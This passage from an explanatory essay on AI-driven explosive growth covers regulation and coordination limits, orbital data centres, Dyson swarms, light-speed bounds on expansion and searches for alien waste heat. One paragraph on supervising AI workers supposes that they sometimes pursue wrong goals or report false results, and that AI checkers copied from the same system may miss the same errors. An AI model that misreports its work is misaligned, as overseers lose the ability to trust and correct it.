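| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Preference for human-made goods | 1–10% |
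| The poor record of past technologies in speeding up growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives this century. If the nine obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them prevented it would be between 9% and 57%. They think the obstacles are correlated, since an AI clever enough to get around one could probably get around others. This is plausible for land or research but less so for regulation, because more capable AI might frighten governments into stricter rules.

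Three ways to regulate AI are limits on the largest training runs, bans on using AI for certain work, and copyright rules that keep data out of training. The largest training runs are easy to regulate at first because they need huge data centres. But by some estimates, better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given ability every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match the original system after ten years with 180 to 10,000 times less computation, and a government would need much more intrusive surveillance to enforce the same limit.

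Bans on certain uses would work differently, because each would reserve a task for people. If human supervision or decisions made up a quarter of all tasks and σ were one-third, output could grow only eightfold under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. That would still leave room for a few years of very fast growth, but it is a much tighter limit than any estimate of the one set by sunlight.

Binder doubts that restrictions would last. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state, and if the United States held back while China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. A two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This is the main argument for the claim that competition makes restraint unstable, which is listed among the topics of Moorhouse's interview with Binder.

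Erdil and Besiroglu cite England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans. This is decent evidence that useful technology spreads despite such bans. It is weaker evidence about countries that agree to hold back together, because England was trying to keep a lead over its rivals while its own factories grew as fast as they could.

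Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite them, as an example of imperfect control that failed to stop proliferation, but the record can also support the opposite conclusion. Eight decades after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. However, a country that gave up automated industry would forgo enormous wealth, which is not true of giving up a nuclear arsenal.

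An industrial explosion would be difficult to hide, much more so than improvements in software. In the transition Binder describes, the electricity supply takes about four years to double, and satellites can detect power stations, mines and steel mills. That gives other countries time to notice a violation and respond before the violator has pulled far ahead.

Two proposals from November 2026 give an early test of coordination between AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that these companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Within days, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity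 figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

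A leading company has proposed limits and a rival has offered help, which suggests that competition doesn't rule out restraint entirely. But no one has had to give anything up for either proposal yet. By early December there was no agreed limit, and the dispute over perplexity shows that it may be hard to write one that companies can't get around. Restraint won't really be tested until a company has to stop at a limit while a competitor is close behind, or a country outside the agreement starts to gain from staying out.

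The proposals also target a different problem. OpenAI's limits would apply to AI that exceeds human ability, but Binder's economy needs only AI that matches it, so the companies could keep to their agreement while robots doubled the number of factories every year. The Manchester Compact might slow growth more if "human oversight" came to mean that a person had to approve many individual decisions, not just set the overall direction.

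Jones gives one reason why governments might restrict AI early. Weak links delay AI's benefits because most of them must be removed before growth speeds up, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. People could therefore suffer serious harm from AI before they saw much of the wealth, and a government that had seen only the harm would find restrictions easier to justify.

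The objection in Vasco Grilo's repost of Moorhouse's interview, that Binder shows what is possible and not what is likely, is strongest here, because input-output tables contain no information about what parliaments will allow. Erdil and Besiroglu give probabilities, but these are their judgements, and there is no data set of technologies that could multiply output tenfold to check them against. Researchers can measure how long permits and grid connections delay a project under present rules, but not what governments will decide about an economy that doubles every year.

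### Coordinating many specialists

Specialists produce more than generalists, but they have to coordinate their work. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the difficulty of coordinating often limits specialisation more than market size does. For example, a large city has many paediatricians doing much the same work, although it has enough patients for each to specialise further.

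A simple version of their model gives the net output per worker in a team of n specialists as

$$y = A\,n^{\theta} - \lambda\,n^{\beta}$$

The first term is the gain from specialising, which grows with the level of knowledge A. The second is the output lost to coordination, through meetings, misunderstandings, and people who shirk or hold out for a better deal. Suppose θ = ½, β = 1 and A = 1. If λ, which sets the size of the coordination loss, is 0.05, the best team has 100 members and each produces 5 units. If λ falls to 0.025, the best team has 400 members and each produces 10. In this example, halving λ doubles what each worker produces, and doubling A quadruples it.

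In this model, coordination overhead depends on the size of the team, not the size of the economy, so two teams of 100 produce twice as much as one. An automated economy could therefore keep doubling by copying existing kinds of firms and supply chains, without solving any new coordination problem. Coordination would limit how productive each worker became, but not necessarily how fast the number of workers grew.

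It could slow growth in the early years much more, because firms would have to build in advance for customers who didn't exist yet. If output grows 2% a year and a firm misjudges by six months when demand will arrive, its capacity will be about 1% too large or too small. If output doubles every year, the same mistake makes its capacity about 41% too large or 29% too small. Binder's model leaves out these errors because its planner has perfect foresight.

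AI would probably reduce many of these costs. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a firm can copy its best-performing AI system as often as it likes, while human employees vary in conscientiousness and communication skills. Copies can also exchange messages quickly, and signal delay hardly matters on Earth. But the copies may work for rival owners who keep secrets from one another. Lower costs inside a steel company wouldn't give it a reason to reveal its expansion plans to a competitor.

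Supervising AI workers could also slow growth. If they sometimes pursue the wrong goal or report false results, someone has to check their work, and using people for this would bring back the bottleneck that automation was meant to remove. AI checkers would be faster but might miss the same mistakes as the workers, especially if they were copies of the same system.

Researchers could measure part of this with Trammell's proposed test of larger and larger AI teams, if they also recorded how much effort goes into messages and checking. This would give a value of λ for cooperation within a firm. The effort needed to deal with rival firms and governments would be much harder to measure in advance, because it depends on contracts, trust and laws that would change as the economy grew.

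## Growth beyond Earth: starlight, mass and the speed of light

Waste heat limits how much energy people can use on Earth, but not elsewhere. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An economy that kept growing would eventually have to collect some of the rest in space and use it there, because energy sent to the ground would warm the planet.

### Data centres in orbit

In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would serve as data centres. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company described them as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The FCC approved the constellation, named Starmind, in November. About 17,000 satellites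 now operate in orbit. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that SpaceX must have one Starmind satellite working by 2033, half by 2038 and all by 2040.

SpaceX's constellation of a million orbital data centres would be a very small step towards capturing the Sun's energy. Each satellite can generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, so a million of them would supply at most 250 gigawatts. That is about five times what the world's data centres drew in 2024, and a little over 1% of all the energy people use. Reaching the Sun's whole output would take another 50 doublings.

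The main attraction of orbit is steady sunlight. Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, calculate that a panel in an orbit above the line between day and night collects three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. Satellites also avoid the wait for a grid connection that delays many data centres on the ground, so current interest in orbit is only weak evidence that Earth is running short of energy.

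Launch costs are the biggest obstacle. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, estimates that an orbital data centre would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. At 40 kilograms, it could match the cost of ground infrastructure only if building and launching it cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. A dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram. Parrack and Moorhouse put launches today at $1,500 per kilogram. They find that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth if launches cost about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than every current source on Earth at $50. Only Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, seems likely to get near those prices soon.

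The full constellation would weigh 10 million tonnes by Turyshev's ratio. Launching it at $100 per kilogram would cost $1 trillion, about one and a half times what the four largest builders of data centres planned to spend in 2026. The energy needed for launch is a smaller problem. Putting a kilogram of satellite into a 600-kilometre orbit takes at least 34 megajoules, which that kilogram would generate in 16 days. Rockets burn fuel with many times that energy, but even ten times as much would be generated in about five months, fast enough for the energy supply to double every year.

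Critics often say that cooling would be impossible in a vacuum. New Atlas gives each Starmind satellite 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. If both sides radiate perfectly, shedding 250 kilowatts requires a temperature of

$$T = \left(\frac{250{,}000}{220 \times 5.67 \times 10^{-8}}\right)^{1/4} \approx 376\ \text{K}$$

or 103 °C. That is very hot for computer chips. At 40 °C the same radiator would shed only about 120 kilowatts, so the satellites would have to run hot or stay well below their peak power. Turyshev's more cautious design would need 625 square metres of radiator for the same load.

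Parrack and Moorhouse still think cooling is manageable. They estimate that carbon-fibre radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 on the International Space Station, and would make up 2 to 5% of total cost. Part of the gain comes from running at 40 °C instead of the station's −40 °C, which more than triples the heat shed per square metre. A reader of *will we really put data centers in space*, a forum version of the report, noticed that the calculation omitted most of the infrared heat that radiators absorb from the Earth. Correcting this reduces the heat they can shed by about 8%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The estimate is more doubtful because nobody has yet flown such light radiators at this scale. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the solar array so that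 it also acts as the radiator.

Other problems would remain even with good radiators. Parrack and Moorhouse calculate that if 9% of chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, operators would need about 38% more panels, racks and cooling equipment over five years. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds that serving customers on Earth depends on radio or laser links with limited capacity.

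Parrack and Moorhouse expect that, without transformative AI, orbital data centres will matter little before 2030 but could house much of the computing capacity added in the 2030s. By then, chip supply may limit them more than launches do. An industrial explosion might delay the move to orbit, because a fast-growing economy could burn oil and gas on Earth first. This fits Binder's finding that an economy running on today's fuels can grow more than twice as fast as one running on ordinary solar farms.

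### What a Dyson swarm would be made of

Today's energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The first 13 doublings would bring it up to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the other 31 would have to happen in space. All 44 would take 44 years at one doubling a year, or about 200 years at 15% growth a year.

Jiang and Das forecast that humanity might reach this level between 3200 and 3500. The forecast deserves little weight, because they accept that they have no comprehensive theory of the transition, and because their projections for the earlier, planetary stage are inconsistent. With nuclear power growing at 1.57% a year, they project that humanity will reach 2 × 10¹⁷ watts in 2271, but will reach 10¹⁶ watts, a twentieth as much, only in 2636.

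To capture all the Sun's light at Earth's distance, collectors would have to cover 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. How much material this takes depends on their weight:

| Design | Mass per square metre of panel | Mass of the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's thin solar film | 0.1 kg | 2.8 × 10²² kg, two-fifths of the Moon |
| Turyshev's orbital data centre, at 40 kg per kilowatt | 7 kg | 2 × 10²⁴ kg, a third of the Earth |

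The heavier swarm would need about twice the combined mass of Mercury, Mars and the Moon. The lighter one would need less than a tenth of Mercury's mass, but it could not be made with Binder's recipe. Each square metre of his film contains 2.4 grams of iodine, so the swarm would need over 7 million times as much iodine as the oceans contain. Collectors on this scale would have to be made of abundant elements such as silicon, iron and aluminium.

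Energy would hardly slow the construction of a light swarm. Getting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so a square metre of film, with a mass of 0.1 kilograms, takes about 0.9 megajoules to launch. Making it takes about 4 megajoules. In constant sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, the film would generate both amounts in about five hours. This estimate excludes the journey between the two orbits and the mines, factories and launchers, which would probably account for most of the energy used. The journey would also take months, a long delay for an economy that doubles every year.

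Heat also affects the swarm's size. A complete shell at Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating the Sun's whole output from its outer surface, would have a temperature of about 394 kelvin (121 °C). To cool to 300 kelvin, it would have to be 1.7 times as far out, beyond Mars, with three times the area. A swarm closer to the Sun would need less material but run hotter, the same trade-off that Wright found for computers around stars.

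### Collisions

A dense swarm could destroy itself. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, works out what would happen to a swarm whose guidance systems had failed. If the collectors' orbits have become random, the average time before any one of them hits another is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{P}{2\pi F}$$

where P is the orbital period and F is the share of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, this gives two months. A swarm that caught 1% of the light would have about 16 years. The size of the individual collectors makes no difference for a given coverage, because smaller collectors are harder to hit but more numerous.

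The swarm as a whole would fail much sooner. Among billions of collectors, some would collide almost immediately, at around 30 kilometres per second, and each crash could produce hundreds of fragments able to destroy other collectors. In Lacki's simulations, this cascade destroys a complete swarm in about two days. The model treats the swarm as a uniform cloud, so the figure is only a rough estimate, but even a hundred times longer would be less than a year.

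Two circular orbits of the same size around a star always cross, so rings of collectors can avoid one another only if each orbits at a different distance from the star. A swarm dense enough to catch most of the star's light would have too many rings for this. Its collectors would have to pass through gaps in other rings, which would require working engines and navigation for as long as the swarm existed.

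Gravity would disturb even a well-spaced swarm of collectors. Jupiter would alter orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun over about 150,000 years. If a collector's orbit is tilted by more than 39° to Jupiter's, the planet's pull elongates the orbit and tilts it towards the plane where other collectors orbit. If the swarm were as massive as the Earth, the collectors' own gravity would disturb their orbits over about 330,000 years.

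A civilisation could still build and maintain a swarm, but collisions would add maintenance work that increases as the swarm grows, because each doubling of coverage halves the time available to deal with a dead collector. Operators near Earth face a milder version of the problem. Amazon's satellite company, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed Starmind, and the filing cited concerns about collisions and failed disposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX plans to check that its satellites work at lower altitudes before raising them. Air resistance also clears debris from the lowest Earth orbits, which would not happen around the Sun.

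### How far exponential growth can go

Once a civilisation uses all its own star's light, it can get more only by reaching other stars. Suppose that stars are spread evenly through space and supply ρ watts per cubic light-year, and that the civilisation uses all of them out to a distance R. Its power is then

$$P = \frac{4}{3}\pi R^3 \rho$$

For P to grow at the rate r, the radius has to grow at a third of that rate, because power rises with the cube of the radius. The frontier therefore moves at

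$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{rR}{3}$$

The bigger the civilisation, the faster its frontier has to move. Nothing can travel faster than light, so exponential growth ends when rR/3 equals c, at a radius of

$$R = \frac{3c}{r}$$

The last column of the table uses the formula that Nachtrieb and Smith derive, which includes the average output of nearby stars.

| Growth rate | Radius at which exponential growth ends | Time from now |
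|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 300 light-years | 4,400 years |
| 2% a year | 150 light-years | 2,100 years |
| 15% a year | 20 light-years | 240 years |
| Doubling every year | 4.3 light-years | 45 years |

The assumption that stars are evenly spread is weak for the last row, since 4.3 light-years is about the distance to the nearest one. But the conclusion still holds if we count stars one at a time. An economy that doubled every year would use the Sun's entire output after 44 years and need a second Sun a year later, but even a ship travelling at the speed of light would take over four years to reach the next star. Growth would therefore have to stop or slow sharply once the economy was using all of the Sun's output.

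Nachtrieb and Smith also write that expanding to the whole galaxy would allow a few more centuries of growth at 15% a year. Their own formula contradicts this, because the civilisation's expansion would reach the speed of light only 20 light-years from home. Crossing the galaxy would take tens of thousands of years.

Beyond this radius, power can rise at most with the cube of time, and the growth rate falls to 3c/R. A civilisation with a radius of 1,000 light-years could grow by at most 0.3% a year, and doubling its power would take 260 years. Growth would slow further after the frontier passed the top and bottom of the galaxy's thin disc, because the number of stars within reach would then rise only with the square of the distance. The limiting radius is proportional to the speed of the ships, so at a tenth of the speed of light, 2% growth could not continue beyond 15 light-years.

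The speed of light restricts access to all resources, both matter and starlight. A civilisation that halved the energy it needed for every purpose could double its activity once on the same supply, but its further growth would still be limited by the speed of light.

### The luminosity limit and the mass of stars

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* draws the luminosity limit, its ceiling on the starlight available within a given region, as a line through the planetary, stellar and galactic levels of the Kardashev scale, and a further level for the whole universe. With R now in metres, the line is roughly

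$$E_{\max} \approx 10^{13.4}\,R^{1.5}\ \text{joules per year}$$

This estimate rises much more slowly than the cube of the distance because it averages over the empty space between planets, stars and galaxies. It is roughly right across enormous ranges of distance but inaccurate inside a solar system. At Earth's distance from the Sun, for example, it gives only about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that passes through a sphere of that radius.

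All ten of the paper's scenarios for Earth in a thousand years fall below the line. In eight of them, people draw on resources beyond the Earth, often as far away as Neptune, but most of these scenarios use only a few times as much energy as today. One that extends from Venus to Neptune uses just a third more than today. The highest energy use is about 17,000 times today's, which is still less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Wide expansion and modest energy use can therefore be combined in a consistent scenario. This is weak evidence of what is likely, because Haqq-Misra and colleagues built the scenarios from assumptions about politics, society and human needs, and did not estimate their probabilities.

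Starlight is also only a small part of the energy in a star. In the roughly 10 billion years before it swells into a red giant, the Sun will radiate less than a thousandth of the energy equivalent of its mass. Matter falling onto a neutron star or black hole can release a much larger share, and much faster. A civilisation that fed a star to one of these objects could therefore exceed the luminosity limit for a while, but it would give up billions of years of starlight for an energy supply that it could use up.

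The philosopher Clément Vidal has suggested that some pairs of stars in which one draws matter from the other might be living or technological systems, which he calls stellivores. Astronomers can explain such pairs by gravity alone, so their existence does not support the idea. Vidal proposes testing it by measuring the energy flow per unit of mass in each system.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* also places "star-lifting" above the luminosity limit. Star-lifting means removing matter from a star, for example to stop it from swelling into a red giant. It would need at most 2.4 × 10³³ joules a year, a fifth of what the Sun radiates, so ordinary starlight could power it. It appears above the limit only because the fitted line is so far below the Sun's real output at that distance.

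### Searches for alien waste heat

If other civilisations had built Dyson swarms, we might be able to detect their waste heat. A swarm at 300 kelvin would absorb visible light and give off the same power in the infrared, mostly at wavelengths around ten micrometres. NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) mapped the whole sky at such wavelengths. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* reports that Wright and colleagues searched the WISE data for galaxies full of waste heat and found no sign of a civilisation using energy on a galactic scale.

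Such a civilisation could hide from WISE by giving off its heat at a lower temperature. This is possible but difficult, since a swarm at 30 kelvin needs 10,000 times the radiating area of one at 300 kelvin. The WISE result is therefore fairly good evidence that galaxies whose civilisations capture nearly all the starlight are rare.

Single stars are harder to judge, because ordinary dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. In 2024, Project Hephaistos, which combines WISE data with measurements of stars in visible light, picked seven candidates from about five million stars. Radio observations later found distant galaxies almost directly behind at least three of them, and dust in those galaxies could explain the extra infrared light. No search has confirmed a Dyson swarm.

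Suppose a survey of five million stars could detect every complete swarm and found none. Let f be the share of stars that ever have a swarm, and L the number of years that each swarm lasts. If a typical star shines for 10 billion years, the survey should see

$$N = 5{,}000{,}000 \times f \times \frac{L}{10^{10}} = \frac{fL}{2{,}000}$$

Finding none means the expected number is unlikely to be above about three, so fL is probably below 6,000 years. This would fit a galaxy in which every star has a swarm for 6,000 years, one in which a thousandth of stars have swarms that last 6 million years, or one in which swarms never exist. A null result limits only the product fL, so it can't show whether civilisations are rare or their swarms are short-lived.

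Lacki's work makes it more plausible that swarms are short-lived. If a civilisation died or lost interest, collisions would soon turn its swarm into dust, and the infrared glow would fade. A swarm could last for millions of years only if its civilisation kept steering it.

We can also learn little from a null result about which input limits growth. A civilisation might stop far below its star's output because it ran out of suitable material, could not coordinate further expansion, or already had everything it wanted. Its star would look equally ordinary through a telescope in each case. Most civilisations that were still growing would also go undetected. At 2% growth a year, a swarm takes about 230 years to expand from capturing 1% of a star's light to capturing all of it, and its heat would be hard to distinguish from that of dust before it reached 1%.

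High energy use does not guarantee other visible traces either. In a second paper titled *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis calculate what future telescopes could detect in the ten scenarios. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA hopes to launch in the 2040s, might find industrial gases in the atmosphere in up to eight of them. The other two, including the one with the highest energy use, leave Earth's atmosphere as it was before farming.

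Dust might help to show whether civilisations are short-lived or rare, because it can outlast the civilisation that produced it. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, propose looking for artificial grains in lunar soil, which has collected material from space for about 4 billion years. They calculate that finding none in a cubic metre would mean that Sun-like stars typically release no more than a tenth of an Earth mass of durable artificial debris. The heavier swarm in the table would exceed this amount if a third of it escaped as lasting dust. The thin-film swarm would fall far short even if all of it did, so the galaxy could once have had many lightweight swarms even if the lunar sample contained no artificial grains.
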